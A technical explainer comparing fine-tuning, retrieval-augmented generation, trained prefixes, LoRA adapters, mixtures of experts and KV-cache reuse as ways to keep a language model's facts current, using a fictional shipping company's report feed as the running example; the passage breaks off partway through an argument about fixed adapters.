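# Updating language models with prefixes, experts and routing, compared with retrieval-augmented generation

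## How a language model holds facts and the means of adding new ones

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Its developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Much of the text's information about the world ends up in the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, explains that developers freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it. Later conversations with users do not change them. A correct answer about an event after training therefore has to draw on something other than these weights.

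The usual way to give a trained language model new facts is to supply them as text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a text collection for passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's prompt. The alternative is to train small add-on modules that hold the new facts, store them apart from the model, and switch on the right ones for each question. A module can be a prefix, an adapter or an expert.

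Suppose, as an example for all of these methods, that a firm of analysts wants a model to answer questions about a daily feed of company reports. On Monday a fictional shipping company, Tarnholm, reports first-quarter revenue of 410 million euros, a figure that no earlier text contains. On Tuesday it announces that Ines Falk has replaced Piet Aalders as chief executive, so an answer that was right on Monday is now wrong. On Friday it withdraws the revenue figure because of an accounting error and does not replace it. Tarnholm's founding year does not change, and the model should still give it correctly. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes earlier work that sorts facts in nearly this way: a model must acquire new facts, drop outdated ones and retain those that do not change with time. The withdrawn figure is the difficult case because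 the model has no new fact to learn in its place.

### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector.

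For attention, the layer computes three further vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the comparison sets how much of each value flows in. In the standard form that Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, set out, the output is

o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(q·kₗ/√d),

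where d is the length of a key. The weights αⱼ sum to one. If Tuesday's announcement is in the prompt and the question is who runs Tarnholm, the last token's query can match the keys at "Ines Falk", and the answer follows from the values stored there. This is how text in a prompt changes an answer while every weight stays the same.

A token never attends to later tokens, so its keys and values do not change as the text grows, and software stores them for reuse in the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the cache's size in bytes as 2 × L × n × d × s × w, for L layers, n key-value heads per layer (attention runs several times in parallel, and each run is a head), keys of length d, s tokens and w bytes per number. For Llama-3-70B that comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. A company report of 3,800 tokens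 would take about 1.2 GB. Newer designs use less memory per token. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives a figure of 65,536 bytes for Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of 64 layers use full attention, so the same report would need about 250 MB. The cache still grows with the length of the text, so any method that puts more text in front of the model uses more memory.

### Facts in the feed-forward layers

When the prompt holds no source text, the question is closed-book and the facts have to come from the weights. Most of the evidence points to the feed-forward parts, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical model. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote such a layer as

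FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V,

where x is a token's vector, K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K acts as a pattern. If x matches row i of K, the layer adds a multiple of row i of V to its output. The arithmetic resembles attention, except that these keys and values are the product of training and are the same for every prompt.

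Geva and colleagues took 160 rows of K from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every row. The pattern was often a shared last word in low layers and more often a topic, such as television shows, in high layers. The corresponding rows of V were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a row's top-ranked next word matched the word that followed in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but thousands of times the chance rate. In at least 68% of the examples they tested, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its rows. A fact therefore depends on many weights rather than a single row, and each of those weights also contributes to many other facts.

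Stored facts therefore interfere with one another. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from the simplest possible memory, a single matrix W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ that sums one term per fact. Multiplying W by the key of fact i returns the right value plus "cross-talk" from every other fact whose key overlaps with kᵢ. Recall works as long as the right answer scores higher than every other answer by a safe margin. They prove that the number of facts a feed-forward layer can store this way grows almost in proportion to its number of weights, which is close to the best possible rate. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-style models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range across studies at 2 to 4 bits. At 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 2 to 4 GB, and a small module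 proportionally less.

This account fits some models better than others. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, disturbed the vectors for a fact's subject, restored one component at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The early feed-forward parts mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while the early attention parts mattered most in models built on Alibaba's Qwen. But writing a new fact may work differently from recalling an old one. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught new facts to a small Qwen model while updating only some of its weights. The model learned 94% of the new facts when only the feed-forward weights could change, compared with 1% when only the attention weights could. The second study seems more relevant to adding facts,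 and its result favours putting new modules in or beside the feed-forward layers.

### What training on new facts does to old ones

The obvious way to add Monday's reports to the model is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on them. Training adjusts the weights to make the new text more probable, but the same weights hold the old facts. The resulting loss of earlier knowledge is called catastrophic forgetting.

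Two early studies shaped opinion on how to add facts to a model. One of them, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), tested three models of about 7 billion weights on 910 multiple-choice questions about events after their training. Mistral 7B answered 48% correctly unaided, 50% after fine-tuning on the relevant Wikipedia text, and 88% with RAG. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage raised its fine-tuned score to 59%, which suggests that a model must be trained on a fact in many wordings before it can use it. Plain fine-tuning lowered Llama 2's score from 35% to 22%. The test favoured RAG because GPT-4 had written the questions from the same passages that the search ran over, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

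Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. When they trained only on unknown facts and stopped early, the model scored 96% on test questions that the original model had reliably answered. When they trained until it had learned all the new facts, it scored 56%.

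Kaplan and colleagues have since repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and found a similar drop, about 15 percentage points on held-out facts. They explain the drop with a model in which learning a new fact with key kⱼ disturbs an old fact with key kₕ in proportion to the overlap kⱼ·kₕ. To test this, they taught a language model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a country. When the names resembled real ones ("Bergadena"), accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points. When the names were random strings, it fell by at most 4 points, although the model had learned just as many facts. A feed of company reports looks like a bad case, because company names resemble each other and the reports say similar things about all of them.

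The same work offers a remedy, self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its predictions drift from those of a saved earlier copy. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Forgetting is therefore not inevitable in fine-tuning, and the early studies seem more pessimistic than the evidence now warrants. With self-distillation, the analysts must still train the whole model on each batch of reports, and on Friday they can't remove the revenue figure by taking out a separate part.

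### Retrieval-augmented generation

RAG does not change the language model's weights. In the basic version that Ovadia and colleagues describe, a second, smaller network (the embedding model) turns every passage in the collection into a vector, and a database stores the vectors as an index. The embedding model also turns each question into a vector. The database returns the K passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector, and the software puts those passages before the question. The language model then uses attention to answer from the combined text.

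The analysts add Monday's report by adding its passages to the index, and withdraw it by deleting them. Replacing a report takes more care, because an old report that names Aalders resembles the question about the chief executive as closely as the new one does. The model may receive both unless someone removes the old one or the passages carry dates.

Search can also miss the right passage. Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, ran BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by shared words, over 15 documents. It put the right passage first for only 53% of questions and among the first five for 86%. Raising K catches more of the right passages but lengthens the prompt, and Ovadia and colleagues found no value of K that worked best across models and subjects. *FineTuneBench* (2024) also notes that models follow a retrieved passage unreliably when it conflicts with what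 they learned in training, as it would after Tuesday's announcement.

### Prefixes

Attention works the same way on keys and values wherever they came from. The simplest way to use this is to save a report's KV cache and load it in place of the text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) does this with Qwen3-4B, where the cache for about 3,800 tokens takes up 557 MB. Loading the cache saves computation but gives the model no information beyond what is in the report.

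A trained prefix drops the link to actual words. The developer sets aside a fixed number of entries in front of the prompt, treats their keys and values as free parameters, and adjusts them by the usual training procedure with all the model's own weights held constant. The goal can be that the model answers questions about the report as if it had the text. A short KV cache that someone has trained in advance to stand in for a document or a collection is a cartridge. (Some prefixes consist of trained vectors at the first layer only, from which the model computes the keys and values itself.)

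A trained prefix is attractive because it is small. Each entry takes as much memory as one token, which is 131,072 bytes for Llama-3-8B by Singh's formula. A prefix of 256 entries therefore takes about 34 MB, compared with roughly 500 MB for the full cache of a 3,800-token report. However, training the prefix takes compute, and the prefix will lack any fact that training failed to store in it.

### LoRA adapters

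Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes what the weight matrices do while keeping the change in a separate file. Take a matrix W with m rows and n columns. Full fine-tuning could alter all m × n numbers. LoRA replaces W by

W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and the rank r is small. Training adjusts only A and B. (In practice a constant factor scales the product BA, and B starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect before training.) The number of new parameters is r × (m + n).

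In Llama-3-8B, each feed-forward matrix measures 4,096 by 14,336 and has 58.7 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for one matrix needs 16 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 294,912 parameters, or half a percent of that number. Each of the 32 layers has three such matrices, so adapting them all takes 28.3 million parameters, or 57 MB at two bytes each. The file size doubles when the rank doubles. Figuerola Hurtado's adapters for one of Google's small Gemma models had 103 million parameters at rank 64 and 413 million at rank 256.

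Even such a small change can damage old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks, along with other ways of restraining the weights, and accuracy on old facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for self-distillation. The protection comes from being able to turn the adapter off, which leaves exactly the original model. Answers about an unrelated company are therefore unaffected, provided that the system correctly decides which adapter to use.

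With the right adapter on, Figuerola Hurtado's model answered 84% of questions closed-book on the same 15 documents, against 59% for the unadapted model with BM25 passages. This is a single-author study with one run per setting, and its automatic scoring favours the short answers that the adapter had learned to give. Still, it shows that the ranking Ovadia and colleagues found does not always hold.

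### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward part gives way to several parallel ones, the experts, and a small network, the router, selects a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector x by its own weight matrix to get one score sᵢ per expert. It keeps the k highest scores, the top-k, and ignores the other experts. With T for the set of experts it keeps, the output is

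y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where both sums run over T and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two of them per token. Most of the weights therefore sit idle at any moment, and a model can grow in size without a matching growth in computation.

Each layer has its own router, which chooses experts separately for each token. "Tarnholm" and "revenue" in the same question may go to different experts, and "Tarnholm" may go to expert 3 in one layer and expert 7 in the next. RAG normally makes one selection for the whole question. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the experts and routers are trained together from the start, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. They need not divide the work by topic, let alone by company or date.

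Adding knowledge with experts departs from that recipe. Wang and colleagues describe DEMix-DAPT, a 2022 method that gives each domain of text its own expert. When a new domain arrives, the method trains only the new expert and leaves the others unchanged. The analysts could likewise add an expert for each week's reports. This would not overwrite the old experts, but a router trained before the new expert existed has no score for it, so the routing would also have to change.

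## What it takes to absorb a stream of facts

If the analysts add an expert for each week's reports, they repeat the training and routing work fifty-two times a year. Each new expert has to work without making the earlier ones unusable. The model's answers should always match the facts that are valid at the time, and one successful update is only weak evidence that a method can achieve this.

### Adding, replacing and deleting

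Monday's revenue figure adds a fact, because the model had no answer before. Tuesday's announcement replaces a fact. The model may already name Aalders with some confidence, so training has to make Falk more probable and Aalders less so, though Aalders is still the right answer when someone asks who ran Tarnholm last year. Friday's withdrawal deletes a fact, so the model should stop giving 410 million euros as the revenue and should not invent another figure.

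Separate modules make it easy to add facts, but they make it easy to delete one only if its module holds nothing else the analysts want to keep. If one expert holds a week of reports from 200 companies, deleting it to remove Tarnholm's revenue also removes everything else from that week, so the analysts would have to retrain it without that figure. Replacing a fact can leave two modules in the store, one with Aalders as chief executive and one with Falk, and a question about the chief executive matches both.

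Learning facts also differs from learning skills. Wang and colleagues leave continual instruction tuning, in which a model learns one task after another, out of their survey because it mainly teaches skills. Summarizing company reports is a skill that a model can practise on thousands of reports, and practice on one helps with the next. But Tarnholm's revenue may appear in only one sentence, and practice on other companies' reports won't teach the model that figure.

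A stream also differs from a fixed collection that someone loads once. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines streaming data as facts that arrive one after another, and tests a model by repeating the same questions after every instalment. Suppose the analysts ask each day from Monday to Friday who runs Tarnholm. The right answer is Aalders on Monday and Falk from Tuesday on. A system that picks up the change only on Thursday is right on three days out of five, but a single test on Friday would give it full marks.

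### The measures

The table shows what the analysts could check after Tuesday's update.

| Measure | Test question | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is Tarnholm's chief executive? (worded as in training) | Ines Falk |
| Generality | Who runs the shipping firm Tarnholm these days? | Ines Falk |
| Locality | What is Tarnholm's founding year? | The same answer as before the update |
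| Retention | What was Tarnholm's first-quarter revenue? | 410 million euros, until Friday |
| Consequences | Which companies in the feed changed chief executive this week? | A list that includes Tarnholm |

Four of these come from research on model editing, where, as Wang and colleagues report, generality is called generalization and consequences are called portability. Retention, which matters once there is more than one update, concerns facts that earlier updates taught the model, whereas locality concerns any answer that the update should not change.

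A method can do well on some measures and badly on others. An adapter that produces "Ines Falk" for every question about any chief executive has perfect reliability and generality but terrible locality. Handling consequences looks especially hard for a store of separate modules, because the list of companies with new chief executives may depend on a dozen modules at once. The same tests apply in reverse to Friday's deletion, where the revenue figure has to disappear under every wording, along with any growth rate that someone could compute from it.

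### Wikipedia and the news

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) built *TemporalWiki*, one of the early tests, from monthly copies of English Wikipedia between August and December 2021. The whole encyclopedia was about 4.6 billion tokens, of which about 350 million were new or different each month. They created the test questions by comparing copies of Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). After filtering, each month had about 7,000 unchanged facts and between 1,400 and 2,000 changed ones.

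The test model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. The measure was perplexity, which reflects how improbable the correct text is under the model. Lower is better, and a model that assigns probability 1 to every correct token scores 1. After three monthly updates on the new text alone, perplexity on changed facts was 368, compared with 421 for the original model. On unchanged facts it had risen from 351 to 465, a clear case of forgetting. K-Adapter, a method that freezes the model and trains small added layers, reached 333 on changed facts and 325 on unchanged ones. Each K-Adapter update took about two hours, compared with 24 hours for training on the full encyclopedia.

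This is encouraging for modules, but Jang and colleagues added the K-Adapter layers only once and kept training the same ones every month. They did not build up a store of modules or need a router. Their "changed" group also mixes new facts with replaced ones, so the scores cannot separate Monday's case from Tuesday's, and they say that they did not cover deletion. (WikiBigEdit, a later benchmark, tests streams of single corrections.)

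In *StreamingQA*, Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) collected 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020 and about 36,000 dated test questions, roughly half about recent news and half about the past. They trained a model on articles up to the end of 2019, then updated it month by month through 2020. When it answered closed-book, without searching the articles, the updated model improved on recent questions but got worse on past ones, falling to about 5% below a model retrained from scratch. When the system could search the articles, adding the new ones to the index brought most of the improvement at once, with almost no forgetting. Updating the language model as well usually helped a little more.

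For names that appear often in the news, closed-book answers scored about 10 points higher on word overlap with the right answer. Search did slightly worse for such names, presumably because so many passages mention them. Search would therefore suit a little-known company like Tarnholm better. Adding dates to both articles and questions also helped search. The right passage was among the first 20 for 57% of recent questions, compared with 43% without dates. But Liška and colleagues did not address contradictions between old and new articles, like the one Tuesday's announcement creates.

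### A decade of web pages

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built the largest of these streams in *TiC-LM*. It has 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024, with 2.9 trillion tokens available for training. They trained models of 1 and 3 billion weights on part of it, one month at a time, and scored the resulting versions on past, current and future months. Each score is the logarithm of the model's perplexity minus the same figure for a model trained on all months together, so zero means the two models are equally good and a higher score is worse.

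A 3-billion-weight model that trained only on each new month scored −0.011 on current months and 0.082 on older ones. Li and colleagues also tried replay, which mixes old data into each round. When half of each month's training used older pages and the learning rate declined from month to month, the model scored 0.016 on current months and −0.002 on older ones. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, and always used the latest. That series scored 0.037 and −0.003 and needed 2.6 times as much computation. For general web text, updating with replay is therefore a good substitute for periodic retraining.

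Replay is less attractive for a feed in which facts expire. It made results worse on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on the manuals of PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly. In the Tarnholm feed, replaying old reports would teach the model again that Aalders is chief executive. After Friday, it would also bring back the withdrawn revenue figure unless someone had first removed it from the stored data. Li and colleagues mention that replay may require the extra work of removing expired data, but they did not include that work in their comparison. They also used perplexity for all the tests that change over time, because accuracy tests were too noisy, so their results give little evidence of whether a model would give the right name when asked.

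Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested models on questions with right and wrong answers. They continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. On true-or-false questions about earlier news, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.3 points, but 8.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Some of those changes are luck, because each question has only two options, but a steady average still does not mean that a model has kept its facts.

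This study is a poor guide to a company feed for two reasons. First, only 30 to 40% of the web addresses in each collection were new. The collections keep repeated pages by design, so the training also replayed a good deal of old material. Second, the models improved by a similar amount on questions from pages published after the last training data. They cannot have read those pages, so much of the improvement probably comes from a better general picture of recent events and not from recall of particular reports.

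### Answers that change several times

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing Tuesday's case. They wrote about 1,200 questions on artificial stories and 870 on 39 novels. The right answer to a question, such as where a character is, changes 4.7 times on average as the text goes on. They gave 14 models the text in pieces of 2,000 tokens and asked every question again after each piece. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best on the artificial stories, with 66% accuracy. Averaged over all models, accuracy on these stories was 42% for the questions whose answers changed least often and 33% for those whose answers changed most often.

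These models had as much of the earlier text in their prompts as would fit, and their weights stayed fixed. Retrieving the 30 most relevant pieces instead made little difference on average, though Gemini 3 Pro fell to 51%. Some models kept an old answer after the facts had changed, while others switched answers when nothing relevant had happened. So replacing an old fact is difficult even when the new one is available as text. A fair trial of modules should compare them with retrieval's actual performance on changing facts, which is some way short of perfect.

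*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that covers more of the measures in the table. Its questions are about news, changes to open-source software and the histories of individual users. They test whether a model can learn new and updated facts, combine a new fact with older knowledge, and recognize when it lacks the information to answer. The last ability matters for Friday's withdrawal, because the right answer there is that no current figure exists. Both retrieval and training methods showed systematic failures.

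### Streams of tasks

Some recent work on continual learning concerns experience on the job instead. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems sequences of related problems in six fields, among them software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one sequence a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing column names. It does better if it remembers what the names mean, and halfway through, the names change. To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems and computed

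gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀),

where r₁ is the average score with memory, r₀ the score without it and r_max the highest possible score. A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The highest gain was 25.4%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its prompt. Most systems with specially built memories did worse. The changing database resembles the Tarnholm feed in that old knowledge becomes wrong, and systems often kept relying on early mistakes. But a system discovers the database's conventions by trial and error over many questions, whereas the feed states its facts directly. Asawa and colleagues did not evaluate any method that stores what it learns in weights, so their results are not direct evidence about prefixes, adapters or experts.

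*AGENTCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, also tested only memories outside the weights. It compared ordinary sequences of tasks in coding, research and reasoning with sequences built so that part of an earlier solution is useful later. The ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, and stored experience sometimes made performance worse. This suggests that tests on fact streams should also include some later questions that depend on earlier items. Otherwise, a method that has lost those items will look as good as one that has kept them.

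The number of tasks can also be misleading. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (Lou, Fu and Yu, 2026) presents CaRE, which routes among as many as 301 tasks. These tasks consist of sorting images into classes, so their number doesn't show that CaRE could keep up with a news feed. The dataset has 1,000 classes, with an average of 169 training images each. In the 301-task version, the first task has 100 classes and each later one has three.

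For each task, CaRE trains a small classifier, a router and an adapter in every layer of a frozen image model. Given a new image, each layer runs all its classifiers and picks the two routers whose classifiers are most certain. Each of those routers then chooses three adapters and weights their outputs. Lou and colleagues found that this reached a final accuracy of 68% over 100 tasks, compared with 44% for a single shared router that grows with each task. That is useful evidence about routing. However, although CaRE's accuracy was nearly the same after 200 tasks as after 100, the longer sequence only divided the same 1,000 classes into smaller tasks and added no new ones to learn.

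A feed that covers 1,000 companies with 20 facts each contains 20,000 facts, most of them stated in one or two sentences and none with 169 examples. CaRE's tasks also have no classes in common, so each image belongs to exactly one task and the right classifier is likely to give the most certain prediction. But a question about Tarnholm's chief executive matches both Tuesday's module and any older one that names Aalders. Both could give equally certain answers, and certainty alone would not show which module is out of date.

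### What a fixed collection leaves untested

In many experiments with modules, researchers load a set of documents once and then test the model with questions about it, as Figuerola Hurtado did with 15 documents. A KAIST study of LoRA as memory also did not test a stream, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Such experiments can measure reliability, generality, locality and how much a module holds. If the documents agree with each other, the experiments cannot show which version of a fact the model will use after one replaces another. They also cannot show whether the hundredth update damages the first, or whether a router built for ten modules still works with a thousand.

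Testing on a short stream can mislead in the same way. In Lou and colleagues' experiments, a rival method called MoAL was competitive for about the first 20 tasks but then declined steeply, to a final accuracy of 42% after 100 tasks, so a 20-task test would have made it look like a good choice.

A fixed collection also lets researchers choose their settings with all the documents available. But the analysts have to choose a module size, a learning rate and a routing rule before they see next month's reports. Li and colleagues imitated this constraint by tuning their methods on the first ten months only, and they left out a standard quality filter because its makers had trained it on pages from later months.

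## Text retrieval and module selection in one scheme

Besides a module size and a learning rate, the analysts must choose how the system finds the right item for a question and how it uses that item. Both choices apply to text passages as well as modules, so one description can cover the two approaches.

### A common notation

RAG and the module schemes both keep a store of N pairs,

S = {(k₁, c₁), …, (k_N, c_N)},

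where cᵢ is a piece of content and kᵢ is the key for finding it. *xRAG* (2024), which is about compressing passages, writes RAG this way, with the passage as the content and its embedding as the key. For an input x, the system then takes three steps:

1. It computes a query q from x.
2. It compares q with the keys and selects one or more items, sometimes with a weight for each.
3. It feeds their contents into the model at an entry point, such as the prompt, the attention layers or the feed-forward weights.

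A mixture-of-experts layer selects experts much as embedding search selects texts. In *Routing by Analogy* (Lyu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), the router's matrix has one column per expert. The column serves as the expert's key, and the layer compares it with the token's vector by a dot product. But the router's columns are learned in training, whereas an embedding model can compute a key for a report that was not in its training data.

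The table shows the usual form of each scheme. Generated modules come from a hypernetwork, a network that reads a text and outputs the weights of a module.

| Scheme | Key | Content and entry point | Who trains the selector | How often it selects | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | The passage's embedding or words | Text, in the prompt | Makers of the embedding model; nobody for BM25 | Once per question; in some versions, again when the model is unsure of the next token | Yes |
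| Trained prefix | The document's name or embedding | Keys and values, in the attention layers | Nobody if the user names the document; otherwise as in RAG | Once per question | No |
| Adapter for one document | The document's embedding or words | Matrices A and B, added to the model's weights | As in RAG, or the developer of a separate router | Usually once per question | No |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | A column of the router's matrix | An expert's weights, in the feed-forward part | The model's developers, along with the experts | For every token in every such layer | No |
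| Generated module | As for an adapter, if there are several documents | Usually A and B, computed from the text | As in RAG | Once per document or question | No, but its source text is |

When a system selects once per question, the analysts can check which report it used. Mixtral's 32 layers make 640 separate selections for a 20-token question, and the analysts can't trace any of them to a particular report.

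Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, sort modules differently, by where they enter the model and when the system acquires them. A module can enter at the input embeddings, in the attention layers, in the feed-forward layers, or in several of these. It is offline if the system acquires it before serving users and online if the system acquires it while serving them. A prefix trained in advance is an offline module in the attention layers. Doc-to-LoRA, a hypernetwork that turns a document into feed-forward adapters on request, produces online modules. Their formulation has one operator for making a module and another for putting it into the model, but no separate term for choosing among thousands of modules.

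They count something as in-parameter memory only if it consists of continuous numbers, comes from a process of its own, and remains a distinct object while the model is in use. Full fine-tuning fails the last condition because the update merges into the model's weights. An unmodified KV cache fails the second because it is a by-product of reading text. (Another survey, *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), also counts mixture-of-experts layers as memory, since the input decides which experts the model uses.)

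Huang and colleagues still prefer text for tasks that need exact quotation, a record of each fact's source, deletion of particular items, or revision by people. The analysts' feed needs most of these. The preference is a judgement based on how the methods work, because the papers in the survey rarely share a benchmark.

### One cached passage and several

Leaving the unmodified KV cache out of the list of modules makes sense, because in the simplest case it is interchangeable with the text. Suppose the prompt is Monday's report followed by a question. The report's keys and values do not depend on the question, and the report affects the question's tokens only through them. Loading these keys and values from a file therefore gives the same answer as having the model read the report, apart from rounding. In the notation, cᵢ changes from text to a KV cache, and the entry point moves from the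 prompt to the attention layers.

Exact cache reuse requires the same model and exactly the same text before the report. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) use this case as a lossless control in *KVShareArena*, a benchmark for reusing caches. Commercial AI services use exact reuse for instructions that open every prompt. It is much less useful for RAG, where each question retrieves a different set of passages. Shi and colleagues cite a production RAG service in which exact reuse could serve only 8% of requests.

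The obvious extension is to cache every passage separately and join the caches when a question arrives. This is no longer exact. Take one token in the second passage and one attention head. When the model reads the whole prompt, the token divides its attention between the text of its own passage (with the opening instructions) and the passage before it. Let α be the share that goes to the earlier passage. Softmax attention over two sets of tokens is a weighted average of attention over each set, so

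o_full = (1 − α)·o_own + α·o_cross,

where o_own is what the head would return from the token's own passage alone and o_cross what it would return from the earlier one. A passage that the model reads by itself gets only o_own. The error is therefore

o_full − o_own = α(o_cross − o_own).

Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) prove this for the first layer in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, with a further term for the change in the passage's distance from the opening instructions. Later layers start from vectors that are already different. The first passage follows only the instructions, so its cache stays exact in every layer. For later passages, α tended to be larger when more text came before them.

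A program might split Tuesday's announcement in two, so that the first half names Tarnholm and the second says only that "the company" has appointed Ines Falk. If the program caches the second half on its own, the keys and values for "the company" contain no information about Tarnholm. *CacheClip* (2025) describes another problem: models give unusually high attention to the first tokens of a text, and joined caches contain many sets of first tokens.

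Researchers disagree about how much this matters when one passage holds the whole answer. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kamera* that nothing is lost, because the question can attend to every passage and average the results exactly. In their test on two-page documents, accuracy stayed at 57% on questions about one page. On questions that needed both pages, it fell from 41% to 28% in one model and from 28% to 15% in another.

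Peng and colleagues found losses even when a single passage held the answer. They gave models of 7 to 8 billion weights prompts with 13 to 31 passages, and kept only questions that each model answered correctly with the full text and incorrectly without it. With joined caches and corrected positions, the models lost between 19% and 100% of these correct answers. This selection exaggerates the loss somewhat, since any disturbance can only lower a perfect score. The averaging argument holds only for given keys and values, and reading each passage separately changes them.

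The analysts' feed looks more like this second experiment. On general-knowledge questions, losses were larger when the other passages resembled the right one, and the model often gave a name or number from one of those passages. Reports from 200 companies resemble one another in the same way.

Joined caches can be partly repaired. Shi and colleagues tested them on five models and measured how much of the benefit of having the documents remained. With only the positions corrected, the models kept 63% of that benefit on scientific papers, 55% on other single documents and 21% on questions that combine several articles. CacheBlend, which recomputes 15% of the tokens in context, raised these figures to 87%, 81% and 44%. A store of prefixes probably has a similar problem, because each prefix is trained without the others in context.

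### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for a given token, a transformer block with some text in the prompt computes exactly the same output as the same block without that text but with slightly different feed-forward weights.

Let x be the token from which the model predicts the next one. Write a for the vector that the attention part passes on when x stands alone, and a_C for the vector when the context C comes before it. In this block, the context affects x only through the difference δ = a_C − a. The feed-forward part begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W, which is the matrix K in Geva and colleagues' formula. To imitate the context, a change ΔW must satisfy

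(W + ΔW)a = W·a_C, or equivalently ΔW·a = Wδ.

One solution, as long as a is not zero, is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying this matrix by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, the same as the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Dherin and colleagues also show that it has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that meets the condition, and that it has no effect on vectors at right angles to a.

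Real blocks also add the attention output directly to the final result, which would leave the output short by δ. Adding δ to the bias at the end of the block corrects this. The next block then receives the same input as it would with the context, so the same argument applies to every block, each with its own ΔW. In a small 10-layer model trained on regression problems, the two computations agreed to about six decimal places.

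Many current models have no such bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that other weights can absorb δ, and extends the proof to designs that include Gemma, Llama and mixture-of-experts models. At 32-bit precision, a Gemma model with 1 billion weights produced the same tokens whether a short written instruction was supplied as context or absorbed into the weights.

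However, the formula for ΔW contains a_C, which can only be computed by running the model with the context. The proof shows that a suitable weight change exists, but not how to find it without processing the text.

### Why one fixed adapter falls short

ΔW also depends on a, which differs from token to token. For example, suppose the vectors have two entries, and W doubles the first and triples the second. If one token has a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 1), then ΔW has a 3 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. W + ΔW then turns a into (2, 3), which equals W·a_C as required.

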